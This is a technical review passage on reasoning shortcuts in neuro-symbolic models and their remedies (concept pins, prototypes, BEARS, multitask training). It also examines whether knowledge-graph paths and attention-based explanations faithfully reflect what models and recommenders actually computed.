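On MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition task whose training pairs contain either two even digits or two odd ones, the program found 35 shortcuts. This is the number expected if the even digits and the odd digits each had six possible assignments, as in the worked example, since 6 × 6 − 1 = 35. When each concept could appear only once, one shortcut remained. It is probably the one Marconato and colleagues describe, in which the network exchanges even and odd digits. The row for *t* = 1 has this pattern, because it gives every even digit an odd value. A search for exchanges of two values would miss this shortcut, because it changes all the digits at once.

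Requiring each concept to appear only once makes the problem easier to analyse, but it leaves many shortcuts out of the analysis. It would exclude four of the five wrong rows in the digit table, because each gives the same value to two different digits. It would also exclude the shortcut in which the car reports a red light for everything that requires it to stop.

For BDD-OIA, a driving task with 21 concepts, the program stopped counting at 10,000 shortcuts under either requirement. Takemura and colleagues derived the conditions for this and three other tasks from two to eight made-up examples per task, so the count does not describe the real dataset. More examples can only remove valid mappings, so the full training data might leave far fewer shortcuts.

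A shortcut is easy to confirm once someone has found it, but Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has none is coNP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly for every large task. Counting all the shortcuts is even harder.

### How likely training is to find a shortcut

These results are about which solutions exist. If the count is above zero, some set of wrong concepts fits the training labels perfectly, and the labels alone can't show that those concepts are wrong. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that a network may still learn the intended concepts in such a task.

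The number of shortcuts doesn't measure how likely a model is to learn one. Five of the six digit assignments are wrong, but that doesn't mean training will go wrong five times out of six. A task with 10,000 shortcuts also isn't necessarily more dangerous than a task with one.

Marconato and colleagues argue that training doesn't favour the correct concepts over a shortcut, because both get the same score. The scores are equal, but which concepts a network learns also depends on its starting point, how it is built and which image features are easiest to learn. These influences could favour either the correct concepts or the shortcut. A network may easily learn to separate pedestrians from red lights because they look so different, or it may be simpler for it to use a single output for everything that requires the car to stop. The theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger, so researchers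 have to train networks and compare the learned concepts with annotated ones.

For systems that apply their rules through probabilistic logic, Marconato and colleagues prove that if the count is zero and the assumptions hold, every perfect solution is the correct one. This guarantee can fail if the assumptions don't hold. For example, when the true concepts don't fully determine the label, there can be perfect solutions that are not mixtures of the counted maps, so a count of zero would not rule them out. Real networks also rarely fit their labels perfectly, and the theorem does not guarantee how good the concepts are when the fit is only close.

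## Measuring and reducing reasoning shortcuts

To find out whether a trained network has learned a shortcut, researchers compare its label accuracy and concept accuracy on test images whose concepts people have annotated. Label accuracy is the share of final answers that are right, and concept accuracy is the share of intermediate symbols that are right. A network with a shortcut has high label accuracy but low concept accuracy. Only the test images need annotations, so detecting a shortcut takes much less annotation than preventing one by annotating the training data.

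A further test presents new combinations of familiar concepts, or changes the rule. Wrong concepts that gave right answers in training then start to give wrong ones. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, tried new combinations on MNIST-Half, in which a system adds two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 after training on only some of the pairs. They tested three systems:

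- *DeepProbLog* adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that yield an answer under the rules.
- *Logic Tensor Networks* (LTN) use fuzzy logic to give each rule a degree of truth, and training raises that degree.
- *Semantic Loss* penalises the network during training for combinations that break the rules.

On familiar pairs, all three got at least 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. On the other pairs, accuracy on the sums fell to barely above zero, while accuracy on the digits stayed at about 40%.

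Takemura and colleagues' analysis of the same task helps to explain the collapse. They give the training pairs as (0, 0), (0, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 4). If the network reads one digit at a time, exactly two shortcuts give the correct sums for all four pairs. One maps 2, 3 and 4 to 3, 2 and 3, and the other maps them to 4, 1 and 2. Of the 11 remaining pairs, both add only (1, 1) correctly.

### Results on rsbench

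*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a collection of eight tasks with known shortcuts. Three involve arithmetic on handwritten digits, including MNIST-EvenOdd. Three others involve logic. One of these applies random formulas to images of zeros and ones. In another, Kand-Logic, the model must decide whether images of coloured shapes fit the same pattern, and in the third, whether any two objects in a scene share a shape and colour.

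The other two are driving tasks with four possible actions. BDD-OIA has 16,082 real dashcam images for training. SDD-OIA uses computer-generated street scenes instead, so researchers can control which concepts appear together and test a system under conditions the real footage does not cover.

Bortolotti and colleagues compared DeepProbLog and LTN with three models that have no built-in rules. The first is a concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts but learns its own final layer. It received labels for some of the concepts. The other two are an ordinary neural network and CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text. The table gives F1 scores, which range from zero to one, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows label scores on SDD-OIA after the rule was changed to let the vehicle cross red lights in an emergency.

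| | MNIST-EvenOdd, labels / concepts | SDD-OIA, labels / concepts | SDD-OIA, labels under new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| LTN | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Neural network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog's result on MNIST-EvenOdd is the clearest case of a shortcut. The model got nearly all the sums right, but its concept score was 0.06, lower than the score of about 0.10 expected from random guessing. A network that had failed to learn the digits would do no worse than guessing, so this one had probably learned to misread them consistently.

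The driving result is less clear. A label score of 0.80 is well short of perfect, so some of the wrong concepts may be ordinary errors. The new rule lowered DeepProbLog's score by 18 points, as one would expect if the model confused the things a vehicle must stop for. But concept scores don't predict the size of the drop. LTN had a slightly lower concept score than DeepProbLog but lost fewer points, and CLIP had the lowest concept score but lost the fewest. The scores for the neural network and CLIP are hard to compare with the rest, because these models have no rules to replace and the method that extracted their concepts can add noise.

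DeepProbLog shows a similar gap on real images. On BDD-OIA, Marconato and colleagues measured a label score of 0.72 and a concept score of 0.34.

A single concept score doesn't show what kind of mistake a network makes, so rsbench also measures *concept collapse*, the share of the possible concepts that the network never predicts:

collapse = 1 − (concepts the network predicts) / (concepts that exist)

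If a network classifies every input as one of only three of the ten digits, its collapse is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. A network that swaps digits one for one has a collapse of zero, even if it gets every digit wrong. The measure therefore distinguishes merging concepts from swapping them, which matters because some remedies work only against merging.

### Labelling some of the concepts

A concept label rules out every assignment that contradicts it. In the earlier example with pairs of even digits, each of the six possible assignments gives the digit 4 a different value, so labelling images of 4 would leave only the correct assignment.

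Takemura and colleagues (April 2026) propose a way to choose which concepts to fix. A solver looks for a wrong mapping that satisfies all the rules. The program then picks an output that the mapping gets wrong and adds a condition (a *pin*) that ties this output to its correct concept. It repeats these steps until no wrong mapping is left. In their example with four outputs, pinning the second output leaves one shortcut, which swaps 0 and 3. Pinning the first output to 0 removes it.

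They also prove a lower bound on the number of labels. If there are *r* concepts, one label can split the mappings into at most *r* groups, so distinguishing the correct mapping from *k* shortcuts takes at least log(*k* + 1) / log *r* labels, rounded up. MNIST-EvenOdd has 35 shortcuts and ten digits, which gives 1.56, or two labels. The program eliminated the shortcuts with two labels, which matches the bound.

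It cleared six of the eight rsbench tasks, but two of these successes mean little. The version of Kand-Logic tested has eight outputs and needed eight pins, and BDD-OIA has 21 outputs and needed 21. In both cases the program fixed every concept, which the method was supposed to avoid. The full training data might require fewer pins than the few made-up examples these conditions are based on.

The program failed on the other two tasks, SDD-OIA and CLE4EVR, though choosing pins at random succeeded on CLE4EVR in 80% of runs. Takemura and colleagues attribute the SDD-OIA failure to that task's weak constraints. But each pin fixes an output that was still free, so the published method should finish after at most 21 pins on SDD-OIA, and the program they ran may differ from their description.

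They tested the method on sets of conditions and did not train any networks. To impose a pin on a real network, developers need labelled images, and the network has to learn from them.

### Training on several tasks

Another way to exclude wrong concepts is to train one network on several tasks that use the same concepts under different rules. A shortcut remains possible only if it gives the right answer in every task.

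Take the driving example again, with its 26 shortcuts, and add a second task: in an emergency, the vehicle stops only for pedestrians. Assume that the system knows when there is an emergency. The correct actions are then as follows:

| Pedestrian | Red light | Normal rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Go | Go |
| Yes | No | Stop | Stop |
| No | Yes | Stop | Go |
| Yes | Yes | Stop | Stop |

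A red light alone now has a pattern of actions that no other situation shares, so the network has to recognise it. Only the two situations with a pedestrian remain interchangeable, which allows 2 × 2 = 4 maps, three of them shortcuts. None of these shortcuts maps a pedestrian to a red light alone, which was the dangerous confusion. When there is a pedestrian, the network may still be wrong about whether there is also a red light.

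This approach requires a second set of labels and a second rule that treats the concepts differently, since a rule that also treated pedestrians and red lights alike would not separate them. In the BEARS paper, Marconato and colleagues count this approach among the few that can provably avoid shortcuts, while Bortolotti and colleagues say that only concept labels do so in general. The example suggests that they might differ because the guarantee depends on finding tasks that separate every pair of concepts.

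### Reconstructing the input

Reconstruction needs no further labels. Developers add a second network, a decoder, and train the system to redraw the image from its predicted concepts. If the system uses "red light" for both pedestrians and red lights, the decoder lacks the information to draw the right one, so training penalises using one concept for both.

The penalty doesn't apply if the system consistently exchanges the two concepts. The decoder can learn to draw a pedestrian just as well when it receives "red light". On MNIST-EvenOdd, perfect reconstruction would therefore rule out the shortcuts that merge digits but not the one that exchanges even and odd digits. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) discusses the limits of reconstruction and concept labels.

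A related method, *entropy regularization*, rewards the network for spreading its predictions over all the concepts. It also discourages merging, but by itself it cannot detect a consistent exchange of concepts.

### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) make better use of a few labelled images. Their network turns each image into a vector **z**. For each concept *c*, it averages the vectors of the labelled images to get a prototype **m**_c, and it classifies new images by their distance from the prototypes:

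*p*(*c* | *x*) = exp(−‖**z** − **m**_c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖**z** − **m**_c′‖²), summed over all concepts *c*′

Suppose the only concepts are 4 and 9, and an image's squared distance from the 4 prototype is 1 and from the 9 prototype is 3. The probability of a 4 is e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88.

With prototypes, every prediction depends on the labelled images. To read every 4 as a 9, the network would have to place images of 4 close to the labelled 9 and far from the labelled 4, which they resemble more. An ordinary network can fit a few labelled images as exceptions and still take a shortcut on the rest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia prove that if the vectors for each concept cluster around a single prototype, using prototypes leaves no more shortcuts than labelling every image of the same concepts would.

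They compared the remedies on MNIST-EvenOdd. The table gives the concept F1 score.

| Added to the system | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | LTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy regularization | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Labels for every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Labels and entropy regularization | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| Labels, entropy regularization and reconstruction | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
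| Prototypes, one labelled image per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Reconstruction alone had almost no effect. Collapse stayed at 0.70 for all three systems, so reconstruction did not prevent concepts from merging, which it should discourage.

The result for labels is more surprising. Labels for 4 and 9 should be enough to remove all 35 shortcuts if the even and odd pairs are linked as in the earlier example, since each label fixes one of the two groups. Yet DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.01, so its network had not learned to recognise even the two labelled digits. Training either gave the labels too little weight or got stuck at a poor solution, since the existence of another perfect solution can't explain a score this low. Semantic Loss scored 0.22, about what a network would get by recognising only 4 and 9.

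Adding entropy regularization to the labels solved the problem for DeepProbLog and LTN, probably because it stopped the network from settling on a few digits early in training. So ruling out the shortcuts in theory, as Takemura and colleagues do with pins, doesn't ensure that a network will find the one remaining solution.

Prototypes worked for all three systems with only ten labelled images. To check whether the labels alone explained this, Andolfi and Giunchiglia pretrained ordinary networks on the same images and more than 150 altered copies. DeepProbLog then scored 0.55, so the prototypes made a large difference. On Kand-Logic, DeepProbLog rose from 0.25 to 0.91 with pretraining and to 0.94 with prototypes, so most of the gain came from having a few labels. The prototype version's score there fell to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled image and to 0.42 when two had none.

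The driving results are much weaker. Andolfi and Giunchiglia annotated 126 images from BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts, which is 2,646 labels. DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the system used more of its concepts, but they were still mostly wrong.

(Their baseline of 0.08 is far below the 0.34 that Marconato and colleagues report for DeepProbLog on the same dataset. The set-ups evidently differ, so scores from the two papers shouldn't be compared directly.)

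On BDD-OIA, shortcuts can undo what a model learns from concept labels. As Andolfi and Giunchiglia added more images without concept labels, an ordinary DeepProbLog model's concept predictions got worse, even though the labelled images stayed the same. Training on the extra images rewarded correct actions regardless of which concepts produced them. The prototype version did not show this decline.

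### Reporting uncertainty about concepts

BEARS, the method in Marconato and colleagues' 2024 paper, is designed to make the system uncertain about the concepts that shortcuts affect, without removing the shortcuts. It trains several concept extractors that lead to the right labels but differ in the concepts they predict, then averages their predictions. If one extractor classifies every pedestrian as a red light and another classifies every red light as a pedestrian, the average for an image of either gives each concept a probability of 0.5. Both extractors classify green lights the same way, so the system stays confident about those.

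BEARS trains the extractors one after another. The *t*-th one maximises

*L* + γ₁ KL(*p*_t ‖ average of *p*₁ to *p*_t) + γ₂ *H*(*p*_t)

*L* measures how well the extractor predicts the labels, the KL term rewards it for differing from the average, and *H* rewards uncertainty in its own predictions. The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set the balance between these terms. Predicting concepts independently can leave some probability on "no pedestrian and no red light". Averaging whole extractors also avoids this problem, because each extractor can put all its probability on combinations of concepts that require the car to stop, even if different extractors favour different combinations.

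Marconato and colleagues evaluated BEARS by its calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On MNIST-Half, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error on concepts from 69% to 37%, compared with 64% for an ordinary ensemble that does not push its members to disagree about concepts. However, BEARS increased the error on labels from 2% to 9%. On BDD-OIA, it reduced the concept error from 84% to 58% over all concepts together, and from 75% to 14% for those that determine whether to go forward or stop. The improvement is large, but with an overall error of 58%, the model's confidence is still a poor basis for deciding which concepts to trust.

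The method needs no concept labels, but training time grows in proportion to the number of extractors. Five to ten extractors were enough in these experiments.

Developers can also use the uncertainty to choose which images to label. In a test with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog started with ten labelled red squares, and labels were then requested for the objects about which it was least certain. With BEARS, concept accuracy passed 90% after 50 requests. Without BEARS, it levelled off at about 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects, because the system assigned high confidence to wrong concepts.

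### Letting a language model supply the symbols

Developers can also use a pretrained language model, instead of a concept extractor trained under the rules, to turn the input into symbols or write a program. A symbolic engine then computes the answer. The engine guarantees that the computation is correct, but the symbols or program it is given may be wrong. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025) tested the version in which the model extracts the symbols and a person writes the program, using models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a short story are related, the best such system was 39 percentage points more accurate than the best system trained under the rules. It also stayed accurate as questions required more steps, while Gemini without the program became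 less accurate. However, the systems trained under the rules did better on three of the five benchmarks, including sums of handwritten digits.

Stein and colleagues then looked at questions that Scallop, a trained system, got right and Gemini with a program got wrong. On CLUTRR, none of Scallop's correct answers in this group came from the correct facts. In one story, Gemini extracted the right relationships but the program lacked the rules to reach the answer, while Scallop invented the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son and answered correctly. The group excludes every question that both systems got right, so the result doesn't mean that Scallop always invents its facts. The story does show that the program can be at fault even when the translation is correct. Letting the language model write the program adds another source of error. In an example from CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about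 images of simple objects, ChatGPT wrote the wrong code, so running it exactly gave the wrong answer every time. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes, but a symbolic engine still can't check whether the program it receives matches the question.

### From digits to larger systems

The rules create the basic ambiguity, so a larger network trained only on actions would have the same problem.

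The remedies work much less well on real images. Prototypes raised concept scores above 0.9 on digits and coloured shapes but only to 0.16 on real driving images. Every MNIST image shows one centred digit, and digits of the same kind look alike. A street scene can contain many of the 21 concepts at once, some small or partly hidden, so a single prototype is much less useful for recognising a concept. In their 2026 introduction to the subject, Marconato and colleagues still list finding effective remedies that need little annotation as an open problem.

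Pretraining changes the comparison, because a large model may have learned what a pedestrian looks like before it is given the traffic rules. Stein and colleagues found that larger pretrained models came closer to matching the systems trained for each task and sometimes outperformed them. They were also less fragile. Slight noise in images of handwritten formulas lowered the trained system's accuracy by 21 percentage points and the pretrained one's by 6. But if developers train such a model further on the final answers alone, they bring back the incentive to use whatever concepts give the right answer. The digit experiments can't measure how far pretraining protects a model from this, because they mostly train small networks from scratch.

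## Human judgements of the explanations

People who read the explanation that a neural-symbolic model displays can judge whether it is plausible, but they can't tell whether it is faithful. The path shown may have decided the answer or had no effect on it, whether or not it makes sense to the reader.

### How attention weights became explanations

A graph encoder already computes attention weights to mix path vectors, and each path can be read as a chain of named relations, so the most heavily weighted path became a convenient explanation. Raman and colleagues cite KagNet and MHGRN among the models presented this way. They write that the practice assumes models base their predictions on meaningful paths, as people do, and that this accounts for their gains in accuracy.

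However, a path's weight is its share of the mixture, which can differ from its effect on the score. Suppose a model's graph score is the weighted average of two path values. Path A has a weight of 0.7 and a value of 0.1, and path B has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1.0. The score is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. The model would display path A, although path B contributes about four fifths of the score. The weights also always add up to one, so some path has the highest weight even if the final classifier ignores the graph.

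Liu warns in *Path-Level Explainability in Knowledge Graph Recommenders*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, that attention scores often fail to match a recommender's true reasoning. But Liu later calls explanations from attention weights and paths faithful because they reflect the model's internal computation. The warning seems right, since a model can compute a number internally without that number determining its output.

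### Ratings of graph paths

Raman and colleagues asked people to judge the paths MHGRN displayed. From each test set, they sampled 30 questions that the model had answered correctly, and they used both the original ConceptNet and the version corrupted by their learned policy. For every candidate answer, they took the path with the most attention. Three people rated its *readability* (whether the path makes sense) and its *usability* (whether it is relevant to the question and answer). The table gives the averages after a majority vote, on a scale from zero to one.

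| | Readability | Usability |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, original graph | 0.360 | 0.081 |
| CommonsenseQA, corrupted graph | 0.353 | 0.115 |
| OpenBookQA, original graph | 0.357 | 0.111 |
| OpenBookQA, corrupted graph | 0.199 | 0.100 |

One question was about James, who decided not to print some cards because he wanted to be more personal. From the original graph, the model displayed (print, Antonym, handwritten), which the raters found readable and relevant. From the corrupted graph it displayed (print, NotDesires, handwritten), which scored zero on both. (The paper gives the first path a usability of 2.0, although the scale ends at 1. This may be a misprint, or the raters may have used a wider scale.)

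The study's design accounts for part of the low usability scores. The raters saw paths for wrong answers as well as right ones, and a path that links a question to a wrong answer will often seem irrelevant. If only paths to the right answer could count as relevant, the highest possible average would be 0.20 on CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, and 0.25 on OpenBookQA, which has four. The scores for the original graph would then mean that raters found just over 40% of the paths to right answers relevant. Raman and colleagues don't report the two kinds of path separately, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

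The rise in usability on CommonsenseQA after corruption is probably noise. With 30 questions and five options, there were at most 150 paths per graph, so the rise is about five paths. The fall in readability on OpenBookQA is about 19 paths out of 120, which is harder to explain by chance.

The raters also often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement among several raters exceeds what chance would produce:

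κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs of raters who agree, averaged over the items, and *P*ₑ is the share expected if they answered at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa here was 0.19, which Raman and colleagues call slight. For example, if raters call 36% of paths readable, two of them would agree by chance 0.36² + 0.64² = 54% of the time. With a kappa of 0.19, they would agree only 63% of the time. The majority vote doesn't show this disagreement, because it counts a path that two of three people found readable the same as one that all three did.

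Raman and colleagues suggest that corruption mattered less on CommonsenseQA because its questions come from ConceptNet, so even a corrupted path is likely to overlap with the question. That could explain why usability stayed stable, but not why readability did, since readability concerns whether the path makes sense on its own.

They also compared the human ratings with their measures of how much the graph had changed, and report correlations of 0.845 for the aggregated triple score and 0.932 for each of the structural measures. They take these correlations as validating the measures. But the table has only four averages for each kind of rating, which is too few to validate a measure, and those averages don't reproduce the reported correlations. For the triple score, they give a correlation of about 0.66 with readability and −0.41 with usability.

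A more important problem is their comparison of people with the model. They write that MHGRN "successfully utilizes all KG paths" in the study, while people struggle to read or use them. The study selected questions the model got right, but a right answer doesn't show that the displayed path helped. On OpenBookQA, MHGRN hardly needed the facts, so many of its displayed paths may have been irrelevant to the model as well as to the raters.

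The selection also leaves out incorrectly answered questions, where an explanation would be most useful. Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs the explanation to look worse when the answer is wrong. Testing that would require ratings for both correctly and incorrectly answered questions.

### Ratings of responses to swapped relations

Okonkwo and Arpinar had people judge responses instead of paths. Three raters compared GPT-4o's responses to the true and swapped relations in 100 turns from OpenDialKG, without being told which was which. They preferred the response to the true relation in 53% of cases and the one to the swapped relation in 8%. In 58% of cases they couldn't tell which response came from the swapped relation.

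The slides don't give the wording of either question or account for the other 39% of preferences, which were presumably ties. The detection question must have allowed an answer such as "can't tell", because raters forced to choose would have got about 50% right by guessing, more than the 42% that remain. The results also depend on whether raters saw the supplied fact, since without it they needed to know the film or book to spot an error.

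The two results are compatible, because people can prefer one response without knowing that the other is corrupted. Raters expressed a preference in 61% of cases but identified the corrupted response in at most 42%, so in at least 19% they had a preference without identifying the corrupted response. For example, when a false label leads the model from a film to an actor's sporting roles, a reader may find the response less relevant.

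The raters' preferences are evidence against Okonkwo and Arpinar's claim that models mostly use entities, although they conclude that people confirm it. If the relation had no effect, the two responses would differ only by chance, and raters should prefer each about equally often. Instead, they preferred the true version in 53% of cases and the swapped version in 8%, a split that would then be extremely unlikely. If the 8% reflects differences unrelated to the label, about as many preferences for the true version should too. That leaves roughly 45% of cases in which the label made a difference that raters noticed, which contradicts the phrase "left no trace" in the slides.

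The preferences still don't show that the true relation improved the response. The swapped relation may have made it worse, and a prompt with only the two names might have done as well as one with the true relation. Okonkwo and Arpinar had responses to the names-only prompt, so they could have settled this by asking raters to compare those with the responses to the true relation.

They also report that raters failed to detect the corruption in 95% of turns with a sensitivity score of zero. This adds little, because the two responses in those turns were worded identically and there was nothing to detect. Including these turns also raises the overall failure rate, which was 58%. If they made up 30 of the 100 turns, raters would have failed on about 42% of the others.

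### Reviews as a substitute for raters

Liu compared the paths that five recommenders displayed on Amazon purchases of beauty products, mobile phones and clothing. Liu's thesis used customers' reviews as a stand-in for human judgement, counting an explanation as good if the things it named also appeared in the customer's reviews. An explanation's precision is |*S* ∩ *G*| / (|*S*| + 1), where *S* is the set of things it names and *G* is the set of terms in the reviews. The added 1 penalises short explanations, so a single correct word scores only 0.5.

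Liu measures faithfulness separately, by sampling about 1,000 paths that connect a customer to products in the training graph and counting how often each sequence of relations occurs. The thesis then compares this distribution, *F*, with the distribution *Q* in the displayed paths, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

*D*(*Q*, *F*) = ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*F* ‖ *M*), where *M* is the average of *Q* and *F*

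A divergence of zero means the distributions are identical, which Liu interprets as perfect faithfulness. The table gives the results for beauty products, with a standard measure of ranking accuracy (NDCG, in percent) in the last column.

| | Match with reviews | Divergence | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGPR | 0.543 | 0.013 | 5.6 |
| TPRec | 0.707 | 0.201 | 5.7 |
| TMER | 0.014 | 0.015 | 11.4 |
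| RippleNet | 0.374 | 0.354 | 2.1 |
| KGAT | 0.427 | 0.258 | 2.6 |

TMER ranks products most accurately, but its explanations almost never match the reviews. Its paths can contain brands and categories but no descriptive words from reviews, so the low match rate reflects the scoring more than how sensible the paths look. TPRec's explanations match the reviews best and diverge much more from the training paths than PGPR's do.

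The divergence compares the distribution of displayed paths with the distribution of paths in the graph. Neither distribution shows what changed the recommender's output, so the divergence doesn't test faithfulness in the sense used here. A program that displayed random paths from the training graph would score close to zero, even though its paths had no connection to the recommender's decisions.

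For example, PGPR, which has the lowest divergence in the table, walks through the graph from the customer to a product and displays the walk as its explanation. According to Liu, it then ranks products by a score that depends on the customer and the product at the end of the walk, so two different walks to the same product would give it the same rank. The walk explains how the search reached the product, but not why the product ranked above the others the search reached.

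Liu also separated correct recommendations from incorrect ones, which the user study of MHGRN did not do. For TPRec on beauty products, the match with reviews was 0.42 for correct recommendations and 0.10 for incorrect ones. This suggests that the paths might help people notice bad recommendations. But a correct recommendation is a product the customer went on to buy, and probably to review, so its path is more likely to match the reviews regardless of how good the explanation is.

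### Testing whether a displayed path mattered

Testing whether a displayed path is faithful requires changing it and seeing whether the answer changes. Recent work does this for the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) uses a second language model to alter the intermediate steps one at a time. A step counts as faithful if altering it changes the final answer, and a question's score is the share of its steps that pass. *RFEval* (2026) combines a similar intervention with a check that the reasoning, explanation and answer support one another. A careful reader could do this consistency check without access to the model, but the intervention requires running the model again.

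There doesn't seem to be a study from 2025 or 2026 in which people rate the knowledge-graph paths they are shown and researchers also test whether those paths caused the answers. The closest recent work is *When to Trust* (2026). Its system first answers from the retrieved paths, then uses further prompts to simulate bad paths and faulty reasoning, and chooses a final answer based on how stable the answers are. The aim is to improve the system's calibration, not to check explanations shown to users.

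Such a study would need more than one kind of change. If the invented edge counter displays (child, AtLocation, schoolroom), deleting that fact changes its answer, so the fact passes a deletion test. Only a second test, which replaces the relation, would show that the counter ignores the relation's label.

A path can also fail the test even though the model used it. If two supplied facts each suffice for the answer, changing either one alone leaves the answer the same, so researchers would also have to change facts in combination. They would have to make the same changes to paths that the model did not display. If changing those paths affects the answer just as often, users cannot learn from the displayed paths which facts mattered.

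### Relying on a displayed path

Ratings can show whether people would accept an explanation or notice a corrupted fact. This matters because a system's owners may count on users to catch mistakes. Okonkwo and Arpinar's raters often missed the corrupted version, which suggests that readers are a weak safeguard, though specialists checking facts in their own field might do better than people reading chat about films and books. Ratings can't show whether a model used the path it displays, because the rater can see the same path either way.

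Whether a system used the facts it displays matters less to a doctor when those facts are enough to justify the recommendation. Suppose a system advises against a drug and displays the fact that the drug interacts dangerously with another one the patient takes. The doctor can look up the interaction, and if it is real, it is a reason to avoid the drug whether or not the system used it. But if the system recommends one of several suitable drugs and displays only that it treats the patient's disease, that fact can be true without explaining why the system chose that drug over the others. The system may have recommended it because of a pattern in its training data that doesn't apply to this patient. Putting the displayed facts in a language model's prompt doesn't guarantee that the model uses them. *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks* found that models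 often rely on internal knowledge instead.

In hiring, a system might rank an applicant first and display a knowledge-graph path that links the applicant to the job's requirements through a programming language. If every shortlisted applicant knows that language, the path can't explain why this one ranked first. The ranking may depend on text in the application that the path leaves out, such as the applicant's school or address. A recruiter can therefore find the path sensible without learning whether the ranking was fair. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the language from the applicant's record and see whether the rank changes, then restore it, change the school or address, and check again.
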